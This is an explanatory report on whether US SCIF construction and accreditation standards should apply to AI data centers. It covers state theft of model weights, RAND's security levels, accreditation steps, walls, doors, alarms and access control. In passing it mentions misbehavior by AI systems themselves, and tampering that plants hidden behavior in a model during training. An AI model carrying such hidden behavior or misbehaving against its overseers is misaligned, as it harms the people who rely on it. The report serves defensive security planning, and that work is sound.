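# Sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) standards applied to AI data centers

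## What a SCIF is and why AI data centers raise the question

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, building or other space that the US government has approved for work with some of its most closely held intelligence. The rules for SCIFs took their present form in 2010. They cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, sound, and the electrical and radio signals that computers give off. In recent years security researchers, some working with AI companies, have asked whether the same rules should apply to the data centers that train and run the most capable AI models. They worry that a foreign intelligence service could steal such a model by copying its files.

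### Classified information and the rooms that hold it

Under Executive Order 13526, US officials classify information as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that officials have divided into named compartments, not a fourth level of classification. A person needs both a clearance and formal admission to a compartment to see the information in it, so a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough.

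The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, governs these spaces through Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. A space is accredited when a government officer, the accrediting official, formally decides that it may hold SCI. ODNI's companion standard, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), lists the threats a SCIF must address, including "compromising emanations" (signals that leak from equipment and reveal the data inside it), accidental observation or overhearing, forced entry, and secret entry, which the building must make detectable. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications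 for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), or Tech Spec, gives the detailed requirements, down to the gauge of the metal studs.

Many secure rooms in American companies are not SCIFs. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, counts over ten thousand secure areas in the private sector and names the Defense Department's open storage area as the most common type. Such a room has reinforced walls, a heavy door, a complex lock and an alarm, and it holds classified material that belongs to no compartment. A SCIF has the same physical protections, but an intelligence agency must approve it against a standard that all the agencies share, and its designers must consider what a listener outside could learn from the equipment inside. Not all SCIFs need radio shielding. Under the Tech Spec, it is installed when a government specialist in TEMPEST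 (the program for limiting revealing emissions) directs it, based on how much signal would reach the edge of the surrounding space that the site can inspect. Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, therefore overstates the requirement in describing the finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. ODNI notes that adding shielding after construction costs significantly more, so an owner wants to know early whether it is required.

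### From a room to a campus

Most SCIFs are small. *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, says they range from a shipping container to an entire floor or building. AI data centers are much larger than most SCIFs, but this difference reflects practice rather than legal definition, because ICD 705 sets no maximum size.

In November 2026 the largest AI data center in operation was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 was second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits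 and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft plans 2,263 MW at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028.

These sites also span multiple buildings. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, and uses 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb for "nearby". Anyone applying SCIF rules to such a site first has to decide whether the secure perimeter encloses a room, each building, or the whole campus, including the roads between buildings.

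The most important rooms are the data halls, where computers stand in rows of cabinets called racks. In an AI data center, each rack is full of GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips that do many calculations in parallel. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how fast links join the chips within a rack and a further network joins the racks into one large machine. A hypothetical campus that draws one gigawatt, of which 850 megawatts reaches the computers, would hold about 6,400 racks and 460,000 GPUs if each rack had 72 GPUs and drew about 133 kilowatts.

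### State theft of model weights

A spy's target would be the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has the weights does not need the data, skilled people and great deal of computing that training a leading model takes. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early models by today's standards. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The original developer then can't restrict or monitor what the thief does with the model.

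By 2024, at least one and arguably two of the most capable AI models of their time had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, starts from the problem of leaks through people and proposes SCIFs and locked-down computers for AI research. It discusses an auditor whose laptop is only a terminal for computers elsewhere. The SCIF in that arrangement is a room for people, a much more modest idea than securing the data hall.

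RAND had states in view. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attacker that a system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who look for easy opportunities and put only moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
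- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

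RAND's scale applies SCIF rules only at its highest level, SL5. For SL4, RAND recommends simple precautions against eavesdropping on equipment and expressly stops short of a SCIF-like solution. For SL5, it calls for protection equivalent to what Top Secret SCI requires and cites the Tech Spec, because a state can get at weights without going through the internet. It can recruit a technician, plant a device, break in, or pick up signals from outside. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80 percent chance of making progress toward the weights through bribery if the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Better network defenses alone would not lower that chance much.

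The SL5 benchmark is best read as a reasonable compromise among experts who could not settle their disagreements with public evidence. They broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. Opinions varied especially on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as emissions. TEMPEST measures address these attacks.

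Ordinary data center standards leave gaps that SCIF rules could fill. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reviewed the most widely used standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson deals mainly with the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment and the staff to a separate effort. ICD 705 and its Tech Spec are public, specific and already in use against the same kind of adversary, so they are an obvious place to start, though not necessarily a good fit for a building full of GPUs.

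### Accredited, built to the specification, or borrowed from

People who propose "a SCIF for AI" can mean quite different things, and the differences affect both the cost and who has to agree.

On the most demanding reading, the facility must be accredited. Only the head of an intelligence agency or a delegated official can grant accreditation, and planning has to begin with an accrediting official's sponsorship, so a company cannot obtain it on its own. A company's model weights are ordinarily private property and not classified information, so ICD 705 does not apply to them unless the government classifies them or places SCI on the same machines.

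A company could instead build to the specification and never seek accreditation. RAND proposes something close to this for SL5, stating that government accreditation "is not necessary". Building to the specification without accreditation is still difficult. Some manufacturers advertise prefabricated or modular structures as built to SCIF standards and ready to accredit without modification, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that these claims may not be accurate. Many requirements also depend on the site. The accrediting official weighs the threats to a particular site and may then accept a substitute for a standard measure or require additional ones, and some of the threat lists that inform these decisions are classified. The published text therefore omits details that only the government can supply. RAND advises consulting the relevant government bodies for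 the full specifications.

The loosest form of adoption is to borrow selected requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists, does this in its draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses what it calls an applicable subset of ICD 705. It replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting scheme and makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. That last substitution deserves some suspicion because, unlike a government accrediting official, a company officer works for an employer that loses revenue when a building opens late. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues think SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 and further rules written for AI data centers.

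A facility must be accredited to hold SCI. Accreditation matters less if the aim is to stop a thief, because the same wall is just as thick without it. But an owner who forgoes accreditation loses the outside check that the wall matches the drawings and has no hidden holes.

### Weights, keys, ideas and the integrity of training

Which requirements are worth borrowing depends on what the facility protects. Thiergart and colleagues choose their subset based on whether the priority is only to prevent theft of model weights and cryptographic keys, or also to guard against sabotage, theft of research ideas and misbehavior by the AI systems themselves.

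RAND put the weights of the largest models of 2024 at terabytes, and suggested that owners could cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example limits, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. RAND cautions that a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief, and recommends assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller, but even a tenth of the data would take about 28 years. A faint radio signal is therefore an unpromising way to steal weights, and an unguarded high-speed cable or a stolen storage drive is a much better one. Weights are also exposed outside storage, because the chips hold data unencrypted while they compute.

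Cryptographic keys are small enough to leak through a channel that is far too slow for model weights. A company encrypts its stored weights with a key that may be only 256 bits long, which the same 400-kilobyte-an-hour channel could leak in about a third of a second. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but the argument for controlling emissions is much stronger around the equipment that handles keys.

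Research ideas, such as a model's design or a better training method, may leak without any technical channel. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and that many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. Soundproofing, phone bans and limits on who may enter a room address this risk mainly in the offices where researchers talk, rather than in data halls.

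An attacker can compromise the integrity of training without taking anything out of the facility. Someone who alters the training data, the software or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) could damage the finished model or plant hidden behavior in it. RAND's 2024 study left integrity outside its scope, but more recent designs and proposals include it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers both integrity and confidentiality. The SCIF requirements that help protect integrity are those that control which people and objects enter, since signal shielding does not stop an authorized technician from bringing in a tampered part.

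## How a facility is accredited, and which version of the standard applies

Builders and lawyers often write "ICD 705" when they mean any of four documents, which explains some of the confusion about whether the rules changed in 2025. ICD 705 itself is a directive of only a few pages. Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on May 26, 2010, and it rescinded the previous rulebook, Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9. It sets out who may accredit a SCIF and who may grant exceptions, and it requires agencies to build SCIFs that other agencies can use. Two Intelligence Community Standards sit below it. ICS 705-1 covers physical and technical security, and ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and sharing. The fourth document is the Tech Spec, which *ICS 705-1* requires officials to keep updating.

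ODNI revised ICS 705-2 in December 2016 and again in March 2022, according to *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022* by Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which is part of ODNI, issued version 1.5 of the Tech Spec in March 2020 and version 1.5.1 in July 2021. Version 1.5.1 only added a chapter on officers from close foreign partners who work inside American SCIFs, so its construction requirements date from 2020 or earlier, before anyone had built a gigawatt AI campus.

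### From sponsor to letter of accreditation

An agency head can name only one accrediting official, who may let others decide on particular SCIFs but keeps overall responsibility. On a building project, a site security manager runs security during construction and keeps the accrediting official informed. The government's TEMPEST specialist, formally a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, reviews the plans. Final accreditation is the result of a series of approvals, according to a briefing by SAME (2024), the Society of American Military Engineers. They run roughly as follows:

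1. An agency with a need for the SCIF sponsors it. The owner should bring security plans to the accrediting official before designing the building, ordering materials or signing contracts.
2. The accrediting official reviews the design concept, often with the help of a pre-construction checklist.
3. The site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers matters such as identity checks, searches and the handling of drawings. The accrediting official must approve it before the owner awards a construction contract.
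4. The TEMPEST specialist decides whether the design needs countermeasures, so that the architects can include them from the start.
5. The accrediting official approves the final design, and construction begins. The site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports any departure from the plan within three business days.
6. The owner submits a fixed facility checklist, which describes the finished space, together with operating procedures, an emergency plan and any requests for waivers. The accrediting official or a deputy inspects the space and may also order a search for listening devices.
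7. The agency issues a letter of accreditation.

ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), the original text of ICS 705-2, requires the agency's accreditation letter to state the approved type of storage, whether people may discuss SCI in the space, and any waivers. The 2022 revision added an expiration date where one applies. Adamo Security says this date is tied to the expected end of the contract that the SCIF supports. The letter covers the space, but the computers inside it need a separate authorization.

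A facility can receive a letter of accreditation without anyone having measured its emissions. The *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), from the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), gives the minutes of an advisory committee of officials and defense contractors. A CIA official told the committee that the agency does no TEMPEST (emissions) testing of contractors' spaces and accredits them if the contractor has built them to CIA standards. That may be sensible for an office full of ordinary computers, but it is less reassuring for a hall full of new AI hardware.

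The later text of the same standard, ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, requires a re-evaluation at least every five years after accreditation. The site must tell the accrediting official immediately about changes that affect security, and the official can suspend or revoke accreditation if conditions are unsatisfactory. The owner of a small SCIF can move its documents to another one while workers fix a fault, but nobody can move 6,400 racks that way. A suspension could therefore idle a whole AI campus or force officials to tolerate the fault.

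Routine upgrades could also trigger re-accreditation. The 2010 ODNI standard requires a SCIF to be re-accredited under current rules after "major modifications" or a change in the threat or in the sensitivity of the work. It does not define "major", so an AI company that replaces its racks and cooling every few years would want the accrediting official to say in advance what counts.

### Mitigations and waivers

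An accrediting official can approve a different way of meeting a requirement, but cannot simply drop it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center defines a mitigation as a verifiable, non-standard method that gives at least as much protection as the standard one, and the official must document that it does. For example, an existing masonry wall may replace the specified stud wall. Other requirements allow no substitute. An owner can't replace the specified combination lock with an untested model, because the government chose that lock for attributes it had tested.

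A facility needs a waiver to fall short of a requirement or to exceed one. Under the directive, only the agency head or a single senior official named for the purpose may grant it, and that official cannot be the accrediting official. The accrediting official must submit a written request that describes the mission need and each deviation, and the agency must report an approved waiver to NCSC within 30 days. A company that appoints its own accrediting authority, as the SL5 Task Force proposes, would have to create its own separation between accrediting facilities and granting waivers.

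The rule against exceeding the standard makes more sense as a way to keep SCIFs interchangeable than as a security measure. If every agency added its own requirements, none would accept another's building. ODNI permits waivers to exceed the standard only in exceptional circumstances with a documented mission need. An AI company worried about a state's top-priority operations might well want more protection than the standard offers. It could add measures freely in a building it never meant to accredit, but in an accredited SCIF, any measures beyond the uniform requirements would need the agency's approval.

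Data centers would probably rely heavily on mitigations, because so much cooling, power and network equipment has to pass through their walls. In ISOO's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025), Tessa Dutko, an NCSC policy officer, described showing a draft standard for data centers, ICS 705-05, to companies that run classified clouds. The companies told NCSC that parts of it would be a major challenge, and asked for freedom to work out deviations with their accrediting officials where they had other protections in place.

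### Sharing a SCIF

In principle, once one agency has accredited a SCIF without waivers, every other intelligence agency must accept it. An agency that wants to move in signs a co-use agreement with the host. If the incoming agency needs a different kind of space, such as open rather than closed storage, it normally pays for the changes. ODNI allows an agency head to exempt a SCIF from sharing only in exceptional circumstances.

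A compartmented area is a zone inside a SCIF for information that not everyone in the SCIF may see. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center defines three types. In Type I areas people view and process the information at workstations, in Type II areas they may also discuss it, and in Type III areas they may store it. Compartmented areas could let several agencies or projects share one secure building. But the definitions mention cubicles, conference rooms, safes and removable drives, and none describes a hall of servers. Anyone with unrestricted access to a Type III area must be admitted to every compartment kept there, so a technician who looked after racks for six projects could need admission to all six.

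Contractors report that sharing works less smoothly than it should under the rules. At the committee's next public meeting, recorded in ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), industry representative Christopher Stolkey complained of inconsistent reciprocity and of customers who interpret the same requirements differently. He spoke for companies that pay for the rebuilding, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But NCSC had already conceded part of it at the 2025 meeting, where Dutko said that one agency may not accept the outer layers of security that another has approved, and that NCSC planned to define what counts as a layer.

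### What route a private AI company has

A company has no claim to accreditation just because its model's weights are commercially valuable, and having the government classify them would not be straightforward. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and an authorized official must judge that its release could damage national security. Weights that a company trained with its own money and data might easily meet the damage requirement but not the one for government ownership or control. Even classified weights would need a SCIF only if officials also placed them in an SCI compartment. Otherwise they could be kept in an ordinary open storage area.

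The most practical route is a contract for the company to run a model on SCI or train one with it, which would give an intelligence agency a reason to sponsor a SCIF for that work. A model trained for the agency on intelligence data would also be much easier to classify than a commercial one. The directive does not prohibit the company from keeping its commercial weights in the same building, but everyone who entered would then be subject to the agency's rules.

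The company itself would need a facility clearance, which is a government decision that it is eligible for classified work, and it cannot sponsor its own application. In May 2025, David Cattler, then head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said processing took an average of 43 days for simple cases and 284 days for complex ones involving foreign ownership or influence, according to the ISOO transcript. An AI company with large foreign investors could well be among the slower cases.

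Under this arrangement, the company bears much of the cost, while the government decides on accreditation. An article by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, notes that contractors own their SCIFs and the improvements in them, although the procedures assume that the sponsoring agency does. Because the letter may expire with the contract, a company that spent heavily to secure its campus could lose its accreditation when the agency's project ends.

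Section 874 of the 2025 defense authorization act set up a pilot program that lets small businesses, universities and newcomers to defense work use a provider's classified facilities and systems instead of building their own. Isaiah Rivers, who represents industry on the committee, described it in the March 2026 ISOO transcript as covering Secret and Top Secret work. The program helps a small AI company with a classified contract, but it offers much less to a company that needs to house half a million GPUs and an unclassified model.

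### Did the standard change in 2025?

In October 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight told clients that ODNI had made the largest update to SCIF standards in 15 years (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025, *Leasing SCIF Space*). The firm wrote that SCIFs now had to have radio shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing ones, if not most, would need a complete rebuild.

According to NCSC, the document its director issued in January 2025 was a memo about old SCIFs, not a new standard. The 2010 directive had let agencies keep operating existing SCIFs under the rules in force when they were last accredited, and Dutko told the May 2025 meeting that SCIFs operating under older rules made up half or more of the total. The memo required agencies to have a "plan of action and milestones" (POA&M) for each non-compliant SCIF by the end of 2025 and to carry it out by the end of 2028.

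NCSC was also rewriting the standards but had not finished. Dutko said that ICS 705-1 and all 14 chapters of the Tech Spec were under revision, and that another standard would replace informal sound checks with instrument measurements. She expected most of the documents by the end of 2025 and the sound standard around spring 2026. One new document, on foreign partners in SCIFs, was already out. In August 2025 the builder DAVIS Construction (2025) still called the changes "upcoming", but told owners that they had to meet the shielding requirements.

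The TEMPEST review was not new either, since the 2010 version of ICS 705-2 already required one before accreditation. Stolley and colleagues seem to have merged the January memo, the drafts and the existing TEMPEST rules into one update. Their mistake is understandable, because the owner of a pre-2010 SCIF would have faced much the same building work under the memo as under a new standard. Some agencies had also set stricter rules of their own. According to Adamo Security, the Navy ordered approved shielding in July 2023 for all its future SCIFs and any that it renovated. Contractors could therefore give different but accurate answers about whether shielding was mandatory, because at other agencies it could depend on the TEMPEST specialist.

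The timetable then slipped. Stolkey told the March 2026 meeting that industry expected the revised ICS 705-1 in the first quarter and thought the deadlines for the plans would probably change. He also said that government staff departures had delayed the work, and that a draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk seemed to rate everything as high risk.

On May 4, 2026, NCSC rescinded the requirement for the plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The real estate firm reports that version 1.5.1 remains in force, that NCSC has said a revision is coming, and that facilities already accredited will not be exempt from it. Individual agencies and programs now set their own dates in place of the common 2028 deadline. The account is secondhand, and the firm earns money when contractors go ahead with projects, which may bias its advice not to wait. But its central claim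 fits well with what Stolkey expected in March. Fisher, writing in July 2026, still gave the 2028 deadline without mentioning the rescission, so the news evidently spread slowly, even among security managers.

Version 1.5.1 probably applied as of mid-2026, and it appears that no general shielding mandate had replaced the case-by-case TEMPEST review. However, the rules are likely to change during an AI data center project. The most important document to follow is the data center standard, ICS 705-05, which was only a draft in May 2025. NCSC has been developing it with cloud companies that already serve intelligence agencies, so an AI company outside that group may have little say in it.

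Section 307 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) dealt with estimating the cost of complying with ICD 705. The committee reported the bill in July 2025, six months after NCSC had set a deadline for the work. Section 317 called for a plan for a single accreditation system across the intelligence agencies, and section 406 would have moved NCSC to the FBI.

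### How long accreditation takes

Accreditation is usually said to take 12 to 18 months, but the evidence is thin. Stolley and colleagues give that range as typical for accreditation alone. In March 2026, Stolkey said only that contractors fall behind *if* accrediting a facility takes that long. The official minutes, ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), dropped the condition and recorded that accreditation times "continue to lag at 12 to 18 months". Cushman & Wakefield puts planning, construction and accreditation together at 12 to 24 months or longer. These ranges are hard to reconcile unless much of the approval work overlaps with construction, and none of the sources gives the number or size of the facilities it counted.

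Even the lower figure is a long time in AI construction. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than threefold in 12 months and almost sixfold in 18. A company that waited for accreditation before switching on its machines would lose much of their useful life.

A shortage of specialists could lengthen the wait further. Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman, who led the industry group on physical security, warned that the government might not have enough TEMPEST authorities to carry out its own guidance, according to the November 2024 minutes published by ISOO (2024). A gigawatt campus would compete for these specialists with every contractor that has an old SCIF to rebuild. The company could ask for accreditation one building or hall at a time, so that the first could open while the others were still under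 construction. Each would then need its own inspection and secure perimeter, and the network that joins them into one machine would have to cross those perimeters.

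## What the standard says about walls, doors, alarms, access and sound

Most SCIF rules concern the perimeter, which is the walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every duct, pipe and cable that passes through them. ODNI requires the perimeter to show visible damage if somebody cuts through it. The strength required depends mainly on whether people leave SCI out when they go home and what an intruder would have to get past to reach the SCIF.

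### Storage categories and security in depth

In a closed storage facility, staff lock all SCI in safes or other containers approved by the General Services Administration (GSA). In an open storage facility, they may leave it on desks and shelves, so the room itself must provide the protection that a safe would. A continuous operation facility has staff in it around the clock. In a secure working area, people may use, discuss and process SCI but may not store it, and they must remove or destroy it before leaving the room unattended.

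Security in depth means having outer layers of protection that make someone more likely to notice an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires at least one such layer, which is fairly easy to provide. A fenced compound with a controlled gate, a building with its own alarms and access controls, an alarmed office area around the SCIF, or a government or contractor compound with a dedicated response force can qualify. The accrediting official decides whether to accept the layer. Security in depth is optional inside the United States, but an owner who has it can build a lighter wall for open storage and allow guards more time to respond. An AI campus with a fence and a guarded gate would have a good chance of qualifying.

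The Department of Defense (DoD) publishes its own design criteria, which it bases on the Tech Spec. DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) matches each storage category to a type of wall. With the response times from the Tech Spec added, the rules for sites inside the United States look like this:

| Category | Wall | Time for guards to respond to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | A (standard) | 15 minutes |
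| Open storage with security in depth | A (standard) | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without security in depth | B or C (reinforced) | 5 minutes |
| Continuous operation | A (standard) | No separate time listed |
| Secure working area | A (standard) | 15 minutes |

### Walls, floors and ceilings

Wall A is much like a good office partition. It has three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum wallboard on metal or wooden studs, two on the inside and one on the outside, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Wall B adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the studs every six inches. Wall C replaces the mesh with plywood at least half an inch thick, glued and screwed to the studs. Some projects prefer the plywood because it protects better against stealthy entry, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*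 (Cofer and Rau, 2022), a set of training slides from the Navy's engineering command.

The builder must finish and paint all three wall types from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, including the parts that a raised floor or false ceiling will hide. Otherwise an intruder could cut a hole below a raised floor and nobody would notice.

For many SCIFs abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a perimeter that withstands forced entry for five minutes, and refers builders to Walls B and C. The five minutes is a design requirement, not a test result. It matches the response time for open storage without security in depth, so the wall should hold for about as long as the guards take to arrive. Wall A has no such figure. A person with a power saw could probably get through wallboard in much less than 15 minutes, so an owner who uses Wall A depends on the outer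 layers of security to raise the alarm early.

The wall designs are suggestions. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's change history for version 1.5, officials added the word "suggested" to the drawings in 2012 so that builders could use other techniques. DoD advises that making a wall thicker than the specification for structural reasons should not require a waiver, although deliberately exceeding a security standard does. The owner of a concrete data hall therefore probably wouldn't need a waiver for walls stronger than Wall A.

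A vault is much stronger, with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete in the walls, floor and ceiling and a GSA-approved door. Builders may use quarter-inch steel plate where the building's structure doesn't allow the concrete, or buy an approved modular vault. None of the categories in the table requires a vault, but DoD lists it as the minimum for open storage in the places abroad with the greatest technical threat.

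Floors and ceilings must resist force and sound to the same degree as the walls. In a single-story data hall the ceiling may be the roof, and a light metal roof could fall short even where the walls are solid concrete. Designers can easily miss this if they think of the perimeter as a line on a floor plan, and Cofer and Rau repeatedly remind them to take a "six-sided approach".

### Doors

A SCIF may have only one primary door, where staff control visitors. The door needs a combination lock and a deadbolt built to federal specifications, plus an access control device for daytime use. The accrediting official may allow secondary doors. Building codes may require emergency exits, which have no handle or lock on the outside and stay alarmed day and night. Pedestrian doors must close by themselves. The builder must secure any hinge pins that someone could reach from outside, so that an intruder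 can't lift the door off.

Server racks need larger openings than people do. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center permits roll-up doors of at least 18-gauge steel if they have alarms and deadbolts on both sides, and double doors if each half has its own alarm contact. DoD limits roll-up doors to areas where nobody discusses classified matters, because builders cannot soundproof the doors. A roll-up loading door could therefore open directly into a data hall but not into offices. Cofer and Rau say that an elevator can't meet the requirements for a perimeter door. If a secure hall occupied only one floor of a building, people arriving by elevator would have to go through a compliant door on that floor.

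### Ducts, pipes and cables

An adult can crawl through a large air duct, so the owner must fit steel bars or a grille wherever a duct or vent of more than 96 square inches (slightly larger than a sheet of letter paper) crosses the perimeter. A duct that measures less than six inches in one direction is exempt. The bars must be at least half an inch thick and about six inches apart in both directions, and the owner must install an access panel so that inspectors can check that nobody has cut them. Metal sound baffles no more than six inches apart can replace the bars.

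These fittings restrict airflow. DoD warns that sound baffles can create enough back-pressure to affect the design of the whole ventilation system, and tells designers to work with the mechanical engineer when choosing bars and grilles. It also says computer equipment can produce up to five times as much heat per unit of floor area as a typical office. That figure probably refers to ordinary network rooms, not to racks that draw 133 kilowatts each. Water pipes need much smaller holes than air ducts to carry the same heat, so a liquid-cooled hall would have fewer large openings to protect. The builder would still have to seal the wall around each pipe, and metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section to stop signals from traveling along them.

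The Tech Spec says electrical utilities "should" enter at a single point, which leaves inspectors fewer places to check. Critical computer systems often need more than one entry point. A DoD document repeats the single-entry rule but also states that redundant utilities must be two separate services that are not routed together. It does not explain how to meet both requirements. An owner could bring both power supplies through one opening, but then one fire could cut both. Asking the accrediting official to accept two openings would be more sensible, and should be possible because the Tech Spec uses "should" for this rule and "shall" for its firmer requirements.

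Utilities that serve other areas may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a mitigation. Otherwise, a plumber might need to enter the SCIF to repair a pipe for the floor above. In a data center, one cooling loop or power line may serve several halls. If each hall were its own SCIF, the shared lines would need approval wherever they crossed one hall to reach another. Making the whole building a single SCIF would avoid this, but then everyone in the building would be inside the perimeter. DoD prefers to keep utilities and building support rooms outside the secure area, which would put chillers and generators where uncleared staff could work on them. The rule on shared utilities exempts secure communication lines that cross one SCIF to reach an adjacent one, so it need not stop an owner from networking neighboring halls.

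### Alarms

The owner must protect a SCIF with an intrusion detection system whenever nobody is inside. Every perimeter door has a motion sensor nearby and a switch that detects when the door opens. The switch must trigger before the door opens by more than its own thickness. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step a second, pauses for a few seconds and walks again. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. The owner repeats the tests every six months. The sensors do not have to cover every square foot, but DoD advises placing them where they would detect movement near the protected material or on the way to it.

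Other rules protect the alarm system. Its control unit has to be inside the SCIF, and only people with SCI access may switch the system on or off. Signals to the monitoring station travel over encrypted lines. The system must have 24 hours of backup power from batteries, generators or both. This would be one of the easiest requirements for a data center to meet, since the alarms need very little power compared with the computers.

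Each partition, an independent section of the alarm system, may have no more than one false alarm in 30 days. If there are more, the owner must have the system examined and repaired and must document the cause, but the facility does not automatically close. Changes in the environment count as a cause, and the fans and hot exhaust air in a data hall could well set off some types of motion sensor. Because the limit applies to each partition, a large campus with more partitions would be allowed more false alarms in total.

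Guards must treat every alarm as a break-in until someone resolves it. They have five or 15 minutes to arrive, depending on the category. They must then protect the SCIF until a person admitted to SCI arrives, normally within 60 minutes, to search it and reset the system. If the alarm system fails, people admitted to SCI must occupy the SCIF until the system works again, or a guard force must watch the outside continuously. A repair technician must start work within four hours.

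These response times suit a room full of safes better than a data hall. A burglar who gets into a closed storage SCIF still has to open a safe, and 15 minutes may not be enough. In a data hall he could pull a storage drive out of a server in seconds, so the guards would have to catch him on the way out. The alarms also do little about a dishonest technician who is allowed to be there. Staff turn the system on when the last person leaves, which may never happen in a hall where people work day and night.

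The National Counterintelligence and Security Center records that in 2012 it relaxed an encryption requirement that commercial alarm systems could not meet. This is a small but encouraging precedent for data center owners who hope to negotiate other clauses.

### Who may enter

The preferred way to control access is to have a person admitted to SCI stand at the entrance and recognize everyone who comes in. Where that is not possible, the owner needs an automated system that checks two of three things: a badge, a personal identification number (PIN), and a physical feature such as a fingerprint or iris. The system must have no more than a one in 10,000 chance of admitting an unauthorized person and no more than a one in 1,000 chance of rejecting an authorized one.

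The first figure is less demanding than it may sound. A PIN must have at least four random digits, and a thief with a stolen badge would guess a four-digit PIN on the first try one time in 10,000. The second figure mostly affects convenience. If 500 people each went through the door four times a day, a system that only just met it would wrongly turn people away about twice a day. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires manufacturers to certify the error rates in writing, but the certificate does not cover whether employees hold the door open for one another. Anyone who lets another person in must verify that person's authorization, but employees may forget to do this.

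Electronic access control is only for use while a SCIF is occupied. The last person to leave must secure the door with the combination lock and turn on the alarms.

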